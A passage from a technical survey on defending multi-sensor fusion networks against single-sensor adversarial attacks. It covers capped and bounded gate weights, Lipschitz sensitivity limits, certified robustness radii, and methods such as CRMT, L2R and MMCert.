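where zⱼ is the raw score, gⱼ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight wⱼ, and ḡ is the average of gⱼ over the free streams. Constrained softmax has the same zero, because the score of a capped stream no longer affects any of the weights. If the camera is at its cap and ought to have less weight, that training example gives the gate no signal to lower the camera's score. With three streams and a cap of 0.4, two capped weights force the third to be 0.2, and none of the scores gets a gradient.

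This also affects testing the defense, because PGD follows gradients too and may miss an attack that moves weight between the honest sensors. A tester should repeat the attack from random starting points and replace the cap with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

In *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, Schneider and Kuhn (2026) measured how much the missing gradients can matter. In one task, a network divided money among 11 funds, with at most 25% in any one. It was scored by the Sharpe ratio, which compares the average return with how much returns vary. A softmax network without caps scored 0.65, and a network capped by Euclidean projection scored 0.44. In a second task, sending taxis to 150 zones of New York, the uncapped network met 84% of demand and the one with Euclidean projection met 72%. The effect depends on the data, though. When the funds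 were 11 sectors of the American stock market, every capping method scored between 0.81 and 0.83.

Their own method draws a line from a point well inside the permitted set, such as equal weights, to the network's raw output. If the line leaves the permitted set, a hard radial projection stops at the boundary. For (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), this gives (0.5, 0.273, 0.227), the same as mixing in just enough equal weighting to satisfy the cap. Soft-radial projection then pulls the result back towards the starting point:

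w = u₀ + r · (q − u₀)

Here u₀ is the starting point, q is the result of the hard projection, and r is a factor that approaches but never reaches 1 as the raw output moves further from u₀. Different raw outputs therefore always give different weights, and the gradient doesn't disappear at the cap, although it becomes small far outside it. On the first fund task, this method scored 0.70, and RAYEN, an earlier hard radial method, scored 0.60.

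The drawback is that the weights can approach the cap but never reach it. In a test on 1,024 optimisation problems whose best solutions lay on the boundary, Schneider and Kuhn found that RAYEN did slightly better, with a relative shortfall of 0.053 against 0.064. The best solution for a tightly capped sensor gate would often lie on the boundary too, because whenever one sensor is much better than the others, its best permitted weight is the cap itself.

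Shifted sigmoids offer another smooth version. Amos, Koltun and Kolter (2019), in *The Limited Multi-Label Projection Layer*, needed a network to choose exactly k labels for an image. They add the same number ν to every score before applying the sigmoid, and choose ν so that the outputs add up to k. Each output stays between 0 and 1. Multiplying by the cap turns this into a gate:

wⱼ = c · sigmoid(sⱼ + ν), with ν chosen so that Σⱼ wⱼ = 1

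With three sensors and a cap of 0.5, this is the same as choosing two labels out of three and halving the result. ν has no formula, but the sum rises steadily with ν, so a simple search finds the right value quickly. In the example, the camera gets a weight of 0.434 instead of 0.5 because the sigmoid flattens as it approaches the cap.

### Gates confined to a range

In an ordinary sigmoid gate, the weights don't have to add up to 1, so the designer can limit each one separately by rescaling the sigmoid:

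wⱼ = s_min + (s_max − s_min) · sigmoid(sⱼ)

The detector that multiplies camera features by 0.2 + 0.8R uses the same kind of range, from 0.2 to 1. Such a range only loosely limits a stream's share of the total weight. With k streams, the largest possible share is s_max / (s_max + (k − 1)s_min). For three streams and a range of 0.1 to 0.9, that is 0.9/1.1 = 0.82. To keep every share below one half with three streams, s_max has to be less than twice s_min. A range of 0.5 to 0.9, for example, limits the largest share to 0.47.

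*GEM-FI* (Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò, 2026) limits its gate values to between 0.1 and 0.9. The gate is meant to make an image classifier less confident about images unlike those it was trained on, which shows that a bounded gate isn't necessarily a defense against attack. A small network computes an energy score, meant to be higher for unfamiliar images. A second network combines that score with the image's features and outputs a gate value for each class, clamped to the range. The model multiplies its class probabilities by these values and renormalises the results, so the gate can change the odds between two classes by a factor of at most nine. Dividing by the sum cancels any change that is the same for all classes, so the gate can lower confidence only by treating the classes differently.

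The gate mostly improved results in the ablations, which add the model's parts one at a time. Adding it to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy from 91.0% to 93.3%, and average precision for recognizing photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar rose from 85.5 to 89.9. On CIFAR-100, whose images look more like the training data, one uncertainty measure improved from 87.0 to 89.4 while another fell from 86.5 to 84.0. These results compare the whole gating module with no module. Mohammed and colleagues did not vary the bounds or attack the model, so we can't tell whether the bounds themselves helped.

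GEM-FI also has a router that weights the predictions of three classifiers, and this is the part that most resembles a sensor gate. The router uses a plain softmax with no cap, and the largest of its three weights averaged 0.87 on easy images.

### Penalties and temperature

Mohammed and colleagues report that their router can put nearly all its weight on one classifier unless training includes an entropy penalty. Entropy, H(w) = −Σⱼ wⱼ log wⱼ, is highest when the weights are equal. With the penalty, training minimises L − βH(w) instead of the loss L, where β sets the penalty's strength, so it favours uneven weights only if they reduce the prediction error enough to offset the loss of entropy. ARGate, a sensor-fusion network, also shapes its weights through training, using auxiliary losses to regularise them.

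An entropy penalty is only a soft bound, because it affects the weights on the training data, and an attacker looks for inputs where the gate behaves differently. Schneider and Kuhn say that penalties in general keep training smooth but can't guarantee that the network obeys the limit once it is in use. An entropy penalty can also discourage the gate from cutting off a broken sensor, so it may give up some of a cap's flexibility without providing the guarantee.

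Raising the softmax temperature T, which divides every score before the softmax, has a similar weakness. At T = 2, the weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) become (0.52, 0.28, 0.20). To raise the camera's weight to 0.9, an attacker would have to add about 4.2 to its score, compared with 1.35 at T = 1. That may make the attack harder, but a large enough score can still give the camera almost all the weight. If the designer sets the temperature before training, the network can also cancel it by learning scores twice as large.

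Limiting the scores makes the bound hard. If a function such as B · tanh(s) keeps every score between −B and B, no softmax weight can exceed

e²ᴮ / (e²ᴮ + k − 1)

With three streams and B = (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35, the weights stay between 0.2 and 0.5 for every input. This method is about as simple as mixing and needs no search or projection. But like mixing, it flattens weights that would have obeyed the cap anyway.

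### When to apply the bound

The guarantee depends only on the weights that the deployed model uses. A cap added after training therefore protects as well as one present from the start, but the model may be less accurate. Schneider and Kuhn tested this on another set of 1,024 optimisation problems, measuring how far the network's solutions fell short of the best ones. With soft-radial projection in place throughout training, the relative gap was 0.026. Adding the projection only after training raised the gap to 0.237, and further training with it in place reduced the gap to 0.029. Part of the loss from adding it late is specific to soft-radial projection, which changes even outputs that already satisfy the limits. But RAYEN, which leaves those outputs alone, showed the same pattern, with corresponding gaps of 0.031, 0.176 and 0.036.

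A fusion model that combines features could suffer in a similar way. If its gate often gave one sensor a weight of 0.9 during training, capping that weight at 0.4 afterwards would give the later layers feature mixtures they had never processed. A model that averages class probabilities should be less sensitive to the cap, because no later layers process the average.

A floor also keeps every encoder learning during training. The gradient that reaches a stream's encoder through the fused output is proportional to the stream's weight, so an encoder whose stream gets a weight near zero learns almost nothing. The sensible approach is to train with the bound, or at least fine-tune an existing model with it, and to keep it at deployment, because a bound that applies only during training is another soft bound.

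### The evidence for capped gates

These methods come from work on translation, investment, taxi dispatch, image labelling and the detection of unfamiliar images. The experiments show that networks can learn with bounded weights, but none involved an attacker who controlled one sensor, so they don't show how well a capped gate withstands such an attack.

Constrained softmax and the projections enforce the weight limit for every input, so the limit itself needs no experiment. An experiment would have to measure how often the uncorrupted sensors' margins are large enough for the limit to keep the prediction correct. It would train the same three-sensor model with and without a cap, run an adaptive attack on each sensor in turn, and compare accuracy on clean, attacked and broken inputs. It would also need to compare fusing probabilities with fusing features, because a cap on the weights doesn't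 limit the size of the features.

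## What does limiting the gate's sensitivity add?

A cap limits a sensor's weight, but not how easily an attacker can change the weight below that limit. With three sensors and a cap of 0.4, the camera's weight can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, and a barely visible change to the image might move it from one end of that range to the other. Limiting the gate's sensitivity prevents this, because a small change in the input can then change the weights only slightly.

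### Measuring and limiting sensitivity

The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change that a function allows. A function f has a constant of at most L if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′

where the bars measure the size of a change, usually as a straight-line distance.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with known Lipschitz constants, explains that multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and its constant is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. ReLU, a common function between layers that sets negative numbers to zero, has a constant of 1. A gate with two linear layers of spectral norms 3 and 2 therefore has a constant of at most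 6. The true value may be much lower, because each layer may stretch a different direction most.

Ordinary training often produces very large constants. In an example from the tutorial, the image classifier ResNet-56 gives the correct class a margin of 10.2 over its nearest rival, but changing the image by a distance of 0.07 removes that margin. A margin can shrink by at most √2 · L per unit of distance, where L is the network's constant, so L must be above 100 here. A network with a constant of 1 has a much smaller margin on the same image, but its answer provably can't change within a distance of 0.24.

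Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, which gives the layer a Lipschitz constant of 1. Engineers usually estimate the norm with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and its transpose until the vector points in the direction W stretches most. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early overstates the guaranteed robustness. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach it from above. They also describe a flawed program that certified 98.42% of a set of test digits as robust, even though attacks within the stated limit succeeded on a larger share.

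Orthogonal layers use matrices that satisfy WᵀW = I and so preserve the length of every vector. Spectral normalisation leaves one direction at full length but may shrink the others, and a stack of such layers can end up barely responding to its input. Designers can add a penalty for departing from orthogonality, but this makes W only approximately orthogonal. A formula such as W = exp(θ − θᵀ) makes W exactly orthogonal whatever values training gives to θ. A third option is to design the training step so that it keeps W orthogonal.

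A designer can give a gate built from such layers a constant other than 1 by multiplying its scores by a chosen number. But if the gate takes the encoders' features as input instead of the raw data, its sensitivity to the raw data also depends on the encoders' constants. If an encoder has a constant of 4 and each gate score has a constant of 0.5 with respect to the features, a change of 0.1 in the raw input can move a score by up to 4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2. With an encoder as sensitive as the ResNet above, the same change could move a score by 5 or more, so constraining the gate alone achieves little.

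### From scores to weights

The softmax that turns scores into weights also has a Lipschitz constant. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that it is 1/2 in every ℓp norm, a family of distance measures that includes straight-line distance. Many researchers had assumed it was 1. No smaller constant than 1/2 holds. At a softmax temperature of T, the constant becomes 1/(2T).

A 2026 result is more convenient for a gate. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that

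Σⱼ |wⱼ′ − wⱼ| ≤ ½ · (largest score change − smallest score change)

The difference on the right is the range of the score change. Adding the same number to every score makes this range zero and doesn't change the weights.

To see why the factor is a half, suppose each score changes by a tiny amount uⱼ. Its weight then changes by wⱼ(uⱼ − ū), where ū is the weighted average of the changes. The total weight change is therefore the weighted average distance of the uⱼ from their mean, which is at most half their range. It reaches half when half the weight is on the streams whose scores rise the most and half is on the streams whose scores fall the most. A gate is easiest to move when its weight is split evenly between two streams.

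In the pedestrian example, the attacker raised the camera's score by about 2.14 and left the other scores unchanged. The bound limits the total weight change to 1.07. The actual change, from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to (0.85, 0.10, 0.05), was 0.90.

Constrained softmax satisfies the same bound, because capped weights stay fixed and the others change no faster than in an ordinary softmax. Mixing the gate's weights with uniform weights reduces the change further.

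Fixing the Lipschitz constant of the layers that compute the scores also limits how far the network can cancel a higher temperature by learning larger scores.

### The content term and the gate term

These results give a bound on the whole fused output. As before, the attacker can change what stream i reports or how much weight each stream gets. Suppose the attack has size ε, stream i's encoder has constant Lᵢ, and the cap is c. The encoder's output moves by at most Lᵢε, and the gate multiplies it by at most c, so

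content term ≤ c · Lᵢ · ε

For the weights, the important quantity is the disagreement D, the largest distance between the outputs of any two streams. The weights add up to 1, so any weight that one stream gains must come from the others. The total weight change counts each transfer twice, once as a gain and once as a loss, so the amount transferred is half the total. Moving all the weight from one stream to another would change the output by at most D, which gives

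gate term ≤ ½ · (total weight change) · D ≤ ¼ · (range of the score change) · D

For example, if c = 0.5, the encoder constant is 4, the attack has size 0.1 and the disagreement is 10, the content term is at most 0.5 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.2. If the attack can move each score by at most 0.2 in either direction, the range of score changes is at most 0.4, the total weight change is at most 0.2 and the amount of weight transferred is at most 0.1. The gate term is therefore at most 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, five times the bound on the content term, and the output can move by at most 1.2.

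If the sensors disagreed by only 1, the gate term would be at most 0.1. The gate therefore needs the tightest limit when the sensors disagree most, which is also when choosing between them matters most.

The designer can measure D on the live input even during an attack, as with the cap's test, because the gate term can use either the clean or the attacked streams' outputs.

*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) derives the same kind of gate term for networks that route between experts, multiplying how far the gate moves by how far apart the experts' outputs are. According to the paper, a gate that also changes the experts' inputs needs a further term. A fusion model would need this further term too if its gate decided which part of a LiDAR scan the encoder processes.

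A sigmoid gate needs a different calculation because its weights don't have to add up to 1. Each weight moves by at most a quarter of the change in its score, but the changes may not cancel out. If three streams all output 100 and every score rises by 0.2, each weight can rise by up to 0.05 and the weighted sum by up to 15, even though the streams agree.

### Tighter bounds

The factor of ¼ holds for every possible set of weights, but the designer can often get a tighter bound by using the current ones. If two streams disagree by 10 and have equal weights, moving their scores 0.2 in opposite directions changes the output by 0.99, close to the bound of 1.0. If their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the same attack changes the output by at most 0.42.

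Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, show how to find the exact worst case when each score lies in a known interval and the stream outputs are fixed numbers. The worst case always puts every score at one end of its interval. After sorting the streams by output, the method only has to try raising the scores of the top one, the top two, and so on, while lowering the rest. With outputs of 10, 5 and 0, weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and scores that can move by 0.2, the fused output starts at 5.0 and can reach 5.82, while the general bound allows 6.0.

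Score intervals also limit each weight separately. By Ataei's formula, a weight of 0.4 stays between 0.31 and 0.50 if no score moves by more than 0.2. For attacks of this size, limited sensitivity acts like a cap whose level depends on the gate's current weights.

Even the best bound of this kind can overestimate an attacker's influence, because it treats a stream's output and its score as independent. Ataei gives an example in which raising a stream's score also makes its output less useful to the attacker, so no single input produces both the worst output and the worst weights. A more accurate certificate has to account for how the output and score change together. Ataei's does this for attention, but it requires solving a larger optimisation problem.

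### Gates with no finite constant

A gate that selects only one stream has no finite Lipschitz constant. If the camera's score is 1.001 and the LiDAR's is 1.000, lowering the camera's score by 0.002 switches the output from the camera to the LiDAR. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes the same behavior in routers that keep the K highest-scoring experts, where the weights vary smoothly until the selected set changes and may then jump. Sparsemax can reduce a stream's weight to exactly zero without a jump, but with two streams its weights can change twice as fast as softmax weights.

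Attention, another common way to fuse sensors, computes each score by multiplying two sets of features, so the larger the values in one set, the more a change in the other affects the score. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Replacing the product with cosine similarity or negative squared distance can help, as can limiting the size of the feature values.

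Altinses and Schwung (2025), in *Stabilizing Multimodal Autoencoders*, regularise an attention-based fusion layer to control its Lipschitz constant. They aimed to make training faster and more stable on camera images and time-series data from industrial robots. They report improvements in both speed and stability, but these results aren't evidence about attacks.

### Why the bound says little about large attacks

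Both terms grow with the size of the attack. In the example, each score moves by at most 2ε, so the gate term is at most 10ε. But with three streams, a cap of 0.5 already prevents an attacker from shifting more than half the weight, which limits the gate term to 5 for any attack.

| Attack size ε | Content term, at most | Gate term with cap and limited sensitivity, at most | Gate term with cap alone, at most |
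|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Limiting the gate's sensitivity makes the bound on the gate term 50 times smaller for the smallest attack, but does not change it for attacks of size 0.5 or larger.

Many physical attacks make changes far larger than that. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers 75 of them. If the numbers run from 0 to 1, the patch can change the image by up to √75, or about 8.7, which is 36 times the certified distance of 0.24 in the tutorial's example. Injecting false LiDAR points can also make a large change, and replacing the whole camera feed can make the largest change the format allows. A cap still holds in all these cases, and its guarantee also holds if the streams output probabilities.

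Limiting the gate's sensitivity helps most against small, carefully computed changes, such as slight noise added to every pixel. A cap on the weights also protects against these, but any guarantee based on the cap alone has to allow for the attacker moving the gate to the worst permitted weights. If the sensitivity limit prevents the weights from moving that far, an answer may be provably safe even when the cap alone can't guarantee it.

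### Evidence from mixture-of-experts routers

Most experiments on the sensitivity of gates come from mixture-of-experts networks, where a router chooses among sub-networks that all receive the same input. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022) analyse when the router makes such a network fragile. For two experts with outputs f₁ and f₂ and router vectors s₁ and s₂, the router adds at most

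p(1 − p) · ‖(f₁ − f₂)(s₁ − s₂)‖

to the network's sensitivity at a given input, where p is the first expert's weight. At p = ½ the factor is ¼, as in the gate term above. It falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and to zero when one expert has all the weight. The network is fragile if two experts with similar weights give very different outputs.

They then attacked an image classifier that selects 2 of 32 experts for each part of an image. This router makes hard choices, so the theory does not cover it. A 100-step attack changed up to about half of the selected experts in one layer. Even so, the network kept a lower error rate than a comparable network without experts over a wide range of attack sizes, though it also started with a slightly lower one (17.8% against 19.3% on clean ImageNet images) and used about 40% more computation. Their explanation is that experts with nearly equal scores tend to give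 similar outputs, so switching between them does little harm.

This is encouraging for mixtures of experts but much less so for sensor fusion. Experts that process the same image can be trained to give similar outputs where the router scores them almost equally. But a camera and a LiDAR supply different data, and an attacker who controls the camera can make the two conflict.

A more recent router limits its sensitivity by design. Yang, Togo and colleagues (2026), in *L2R*, wanted to make the choice of experts more stable and help the experts specialise, not to resist attacks. An ordinary router scores an expert by the dot product of a feature vector q and a learned vector k, so the score grows without limit as the features get larger. L2R first compresses the features, to just two numbers in the main experiments, and then uses the score

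z = φ(‖q‖) · ψ(‖k‖) · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the vectors. The function φ uses a tanh to keep the influence of the feature vector's length within a fixed range, and ψ reduces differences in the length of k to a quarter.

To test stability, they added slight random noise to the router's inputs and counted how often the top expert stayed the same.

| Router | Dot-product score | Bounded score |
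|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear router | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Compressed router, one vector per expert | 67.3% | 98.5% |

The bounded score greatly improved the compressed router, which was very unstable with the dot product. It improved an ordinary router, which was already stable, by only about one percentage point.

Accuracy improved as well. A language model's average benchmark score rose from 39.6 with an ordinary router to 41.6 with the bounded score alone and 43.3 with the full L2R design. On ImageNet, the full design raised accuracy from 74.1% to 76.6%. Limiting a router's sensitivity therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy on clean data.

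Although L2R's score is bounded, its Lipschitz bound assumes a minimum length for q, because a tiny change to a very short vector can reverse its direction and flip the sign of the cosine. The bound gets weaker as that minimum gets smaller. L2R also keeps only the top-scoring experts, so its output can still jump. Random noise is a much easier test than an attack, since an attacker would look for the few directions in which the router is least stable.

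L2R's limit on the scores also caps the softmax weights, but too loosely for a sensor gate. At L2R's settings, a learned vector of length 1 gives scores between −2 and 2, so one of three sensors could still get 96% of the weight.

### Slower reactions to a fault

A sensitivity limit restricts how much the gate's weights can change for a given change in the input, not how fast they can change over time. A gate that uses only the current readings can therefore change its weights as soon as a sensor fails, if the failure changes the input enough.

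Suppose three sensors have equal weights and the gate should reduce a dirty camera's weight to 0.05. The gap between the camera's score and the others must grow by about 2.25. If each score can move by at most 2 per unit of input change, the gap can grow by at most 4 per unit, because the camera's score can fall while the others rise. The fault must then reach a size of at least 0.56. If each score can move by up to 10 per unit, a fault of size 0.11 could be enough. If dirt builds up on the lens at a rate of 0.1 per minute, the less sensitive gate takes at least 5.6 minutes to reduce the weight to 0.05, while the more sensitive one could take as little as 1.1 minutes.

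Either gate can react strongly when a camera suddenly goes black. For a CIFAR-sized image of medium brightness, the change is about 28, far more than either gate needs. Faults that appear suddenly but barely alter the data are harder to handle. If a camera freezes, its image is at first almost identical to the correct one, so the gate can't react strongly until the scene has changed.

Altinses and Schwung (2026), in *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning*, express this limit as a formula. If a fault changes the input by ‖n‖ and has to move the network's internal features by at least m to be recognizable, then

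L ≥ m / ‖n‖

With m = 0.5, the value they use in training, detecting a fault of size 0.1 requires a constant of at least 5.

What a gate can learn also depends on how the Lipschitz limit measures a change in its inputs. Suppose a gate has to reduce a sensor's weight if any of 100 warning signals switches from 0 to 1, and the limit is on the largest change to any single input. A function with a constant of 1 can do this and tolerate errors of just under 0.5 in every signal at once. But standard Lipschitz networks, built from bounded linear layers and functions that act on one number at a time, can't guarantee a tolerance above 1/(2d) for d signals, which is 0.005 here. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*. These networks can't compute a median accurately either. With three inputs between 0 and 1, their error is at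 least one third for some inputs, compared with at most 0.5 from always answering 0.5. Layers that sort their inputs avoid the problem. For limits based on straight-line distance, Brau and colleagues describe networks with a constant of 1 that can approximate any single-output function with that constant.

Altinses and Schwung avoid part of the conflict by separating fault detection from correction. Their system combines camera images with motion data from simulated industrial robots. The detector stays sensitive, with a Lipschitz constant above 2, while the part that repairs the data has a constant of about 0.01. The detector caught 84% of motion-sensor faults and 86% of camera faults, and it misclassified about 0.1% of clean samples. In the simplest of the three robot settings, reconstruction error was 37% lower than with the best competing method.

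The system was not tested against attacks, and its sensitive detector would be an obvious target. In the proposed deployment, data that the detector classifies as clean skips the repair step. A small change that moves the detector across its threshold can therefore make the output jump, so the system as a whole has no finite Lipschitz constant, even though the repair step is very smooth. Blending the repaired and original data gradually would remove the jump, but the system would then respond less strongly to faults near the threshold.

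## Should a fragile sensor be given less weight?

If a small change to the camera image can greatly change the camera encoder's output, while a change of the same size barely affects the LiDAR encoder's output, giving the camera less weight helps up to a point. But it also reduces the influence of the camera's correct evidence, which the car needs when somebody attacks the LiDAR instead.

### Weight times sensitivity

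Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, analysed this problem for a common design in which each stream has its own encoder and one linear layer turns all the features into class scores. With two streams, the fused margin of the correct class over its nearest rival is

M = α₁ζ₁ + α₂ζ₂ + β

Here ζ₁ is the first stream's own margin, meaning how far its features lie on the correct side of the boundary between the two classes, and β is a constant bias. The integration factor α₁ is the rate at which the linear layer converts the stream's margin into fused margin, not a cap. Training determines its value, which has no upper limit and is the same for every input for a given pair of classes.

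Let τ₁ be the Lipschitz constant of the first stream's margin. A change of size δ to that stream lowers ζ₁ by at most τ₁δ, and so lowers the fused margin by at most α₁τ₁δ. The answer can't change until the fused margin reaches zero, so an attack on stream 1 alone must be at least this large:

R₁ = (α₁ζ₁ + α₂ζ₂ + β) / (α₁τ₁)

This is the certified radius for stream 1. The radius for stream 2 has the same numerator, divided by α₂τ₂. The stream with the larger product of factor and sensitivity therefore has the weaker guarantee, and Yang and colleagues use this product to measure vulnerability. The weight alone can mislead, because a stream with a factor of 4 and a sensitivity of 0.5 has the same product as one with a factor of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 4. With more than two classes, the designer has to compute the radius for each rival class and take the smallest.

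*SAGG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar but looser bound, which divides the fused margin by twice the product of the classifier's weight norm and the encoder's Lipschitz constant. The factor of two accounts for an attack that lowers the correct class's score while raising the rival's.

A cap can't protect a two-stream model against unlimited changes. These bounds can protect such a model, but only against attacks smaller than the radius.

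### What one stream gains, the other loses

Suppose both factors are 2, the sensitivities are 3 and 1, the streams' own margins are 2 and 1, and there is no bias. The fused margin is 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 6. The certified radius is 6/(2 × 3) = 1.0 for the first stream and 6/(2 × 1) = 3.0 for the second. Halving the first factor lowers the fused margin to 4, which raises the first stream's radius to 1.33 and lowers the second's to 2.0.

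| Factors | Fused margin | Radius, stream 1 attacked | Radius, stream 2 attacked | Radius, both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| 1 and 2 | 4.0 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.11 |
| 0.67 and 2 | 3.3 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.18 |
| 0.2 and 2 | 2.4 | 4.00 | 1.20 | 1.15 |

The last column uses the bound for an attacker who changes both streams, which divides the fused margin by √((α₁τ₁)² + (α₂τ₂)²).

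Without a bias, the first stream's radius equals

R₁ = ζ₁/τ₁ + α₂ζ₂ / (α₁τ₁)

The first term is what the stream could withstand on its own, and the second is what the other stream adds. Lowering α₁ increases the second term for stream 1 but reduces it for stream 2. The smaller of the two radii is largest when the products α₁τ₁ and α₂τ₂ are equal, as in the third row, so a stream three times as sensitive as the other should have one third of its factor. Cutting the factor further, as in the last row, makes the other stream the weak point. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) pursues a similar balance by training on attacks.

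This rule assumes that both streams favor the correct class. If it is dark and foggy and the second stream's margin is zero, the first stream's radius is ζ₁/τ₁ = 0.67 regardless of its factor. Giving the first stream less weight then adds no protection and shrinks the second stream's radius.

The rule also assumes that attacks of equal size are equally easy on either stream. Camera pixels and LiDAR distances have different units, and an attacker may find one much easier to change than the other. If the attacker can change stream 1 by up to ε₁ and stream 2 by up to ε₂, the designer should balance α₁τ₁ε₁ against α₂τ₂ε₂.

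### Strengthening the other stream first

Ordinary training often balances the streams badly, because a network tends to rely on whichever stream is easier to learn from and then learns little from the other. The dominant stream ends up with a large factor, and the other with a small margin. If the dominant stream is also sensitive, attacking it alone can be enough to change the model's output.

Yang and colleagues propose Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT) to correct this. In an ordinary linear layer, the same weights determine the factors and the margins, so training can't adjust one without changing the other. To separate them, CRMT gives each class in each stream a weight vector of length 1, at right angles to the stream's other class vectors. The dot product of this vector and the stream's features is the score sₘₖ for stream m and class k. The model multiplies each score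 by a separate learned factor, then adds the results across streams.

Training has two steps:

1. Train the encoders, class vectors and factors together, using the usual loss plus a penalty on small margins.
2. Freeze the encoders and class vectors, and adjust only the factors to raise the average certified radius.

For an example whose correct class is y, the penalty in step 1 is

log Σₘ [ Σₖ≠ᵧ exp(sₘₖ) / exp(sₘᵧ) ]

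A stream's term in the sum is large when its margin is small, so the penalty mostly strengthens the weaker stream. With two classes and margins of 2 and 0.5, the terms are 0.14 and 0.61, and the weaker stream gets 82% of the penalty's gradient.

Step 2 maximises the radius for attacks on both streams at once. In the example above, this would make the first factor 0.44 if the second stays at 2, giving single-stream radii of 2.17 and 1.44. A designer worried only about single-source attacks could instead maximise the smaller of the two radii, which would raise it to 1.67.

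### What CRMT achieved

The main experiments used three video datasets, with a ResNet-18 encoder for each stream. Kinetics-Sounds and VGGSound both combine images with audio. Kinetics-Sounds has about 22,000 ten-second clips of 31 human actions, such as playing an instrument, and VGGSound covers 309 kinds of sound. UCF101 has 13,320 clips of 101 actions, and its two streams are color images and optical flow, which records the motion between frames. Both streams come from the same camera, so someone who alters the scene can change both.

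The single-stream tests on Kinetics-Sounds are the most relevant to a single-source attacker. They use PGD attacks of size 1.0, measured in Euclidean distance.

| Training method | Clean | Vision attacked | Audio attacked | Vision missing | Audio missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3% | 61.6% | 11.0% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
| Adversarial | 65.6% | 63.2% | 36.9% | 48.2% | 26.2% |
| CRMT | 75.8% | 68.2% | 32.7% | 56.0% | 59.1% |
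| CRMT with adversarial training | 76.2% | 69.8% | 46.4% | 54.7% | 62.6% |

The ordinary model relied on audio, and attacking the audio did far more damage than attacking the images. CRMT tripled accuracy under the audio attack without training on attacks. With the audio missing, it also raised accuracy from 23.0% to 59.1%, probably because the vision encoder had learned to contribute more. A defense against attacks can therefore also help when a sensor breaks, if it strengthens the model's use of the other sensors. But even the best version scored 23 points lower with the audio attacked than with the images attacked.

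The benefit varied much more when PGD attacked both streams at once, with a total size of 0.5.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CRMT | Adversarial training | CRMT with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-Sounds | 26.8% | 46.8% | 50.7% | 60.2% |
| UCF101 | 43.1% | 43.3% | 59.8% | 60.2% |
| VGGSound | 5.6% | 12.4% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

On UCF101 and VGGSound, adversarial training provided nearly all the protection, and adding CRMT to it gained half a point or less. In another test on UCF101 with three streams, all trained from scratch, CRMT raised accuracy under attack from 39.6% to 43.1% and clean accuracy from 44.9% to 56.4%. The robustness figures come from running attacks and aren't certified, so a stronger attack could lower them.

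Yang and colleagues also tested the parts separately. The orthogonal class vectors alone did not improve robustness. Adjusting the factors without step 1 reduced the imbalance between the streams only slightly, and they suggest that the individual streams had not learned enough for it to help. This fits the formula, in which each stream helps another in proportion to its own margin, so giving a fragile sensor less weight does little good until the other sensors can provide the missing evidence.

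### Teaching the weaker stream what to rule out

Gong and colleagues' late-fusion bound has the same structure, with fusion weights w in place of the factors and logit margins ξ in place of the feature margins. For an attack on stream 1 alone, the bound is (w₁ξ₁ + w₂ξ₂)/(w₁τ₁). They also recommend enlarging the weaker stream's margin, but by training that stream on which answers are wrong.

During training, their method compares the two streams on each example. If one gives the correct class both a higher probability and a larger margin over the nearest wrong class, it becomes the guide for the other. An extra loss then pulls the weaker stream's probabilities for the wrong classes towards the guide's. This loss leaves out the correct class, which the weaker stream still learns from the ordinary loss. The idea is that a blurry image may be enough to rule out some answers even when it can't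 identify the right one. The method checks the margin as well because a stream can give the correct class a higher probability but have a smaller margin, and its guidance could then shrink the other stream's margin.

Gong and colleagues tested this on noise, not on attacks. In predicting the sentiment of posts that combine an image with text, late fusion with equal weights scored 76.9% on clean data and 63.5% with moderate Gaussian noise in the images and blanked-out text. Adding the method raised these scores to 79.5% and 74.0%. It helped much less when the model set the weights separately for each input. Under the same noise, one such model, QMF, rose only from 73.9% to 74.1%, and another, PDF, fell from 74.4% to 74.1%.

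They attribute this to a conflict between the two approaches. Their training enlarges the weaker stream's margin, but a dynamic gate gives that stream less weight, so the larger margin contributes less to the answer. They suggest that the gate could consider the margins when setting the weights. Another possible reason is that QMF and PDF already handled the noise well and had less to gain.

### Certifying by random sampling

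Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, certify a fusion model without knowing its weights or sensitivities. Their method runs the model on only a small random selection of elements, such as pixels or video frames, from each stream. It repeats this with new selections and takes a majority vote. The attacker may change a limited number of elements in each stream, but by any amount.

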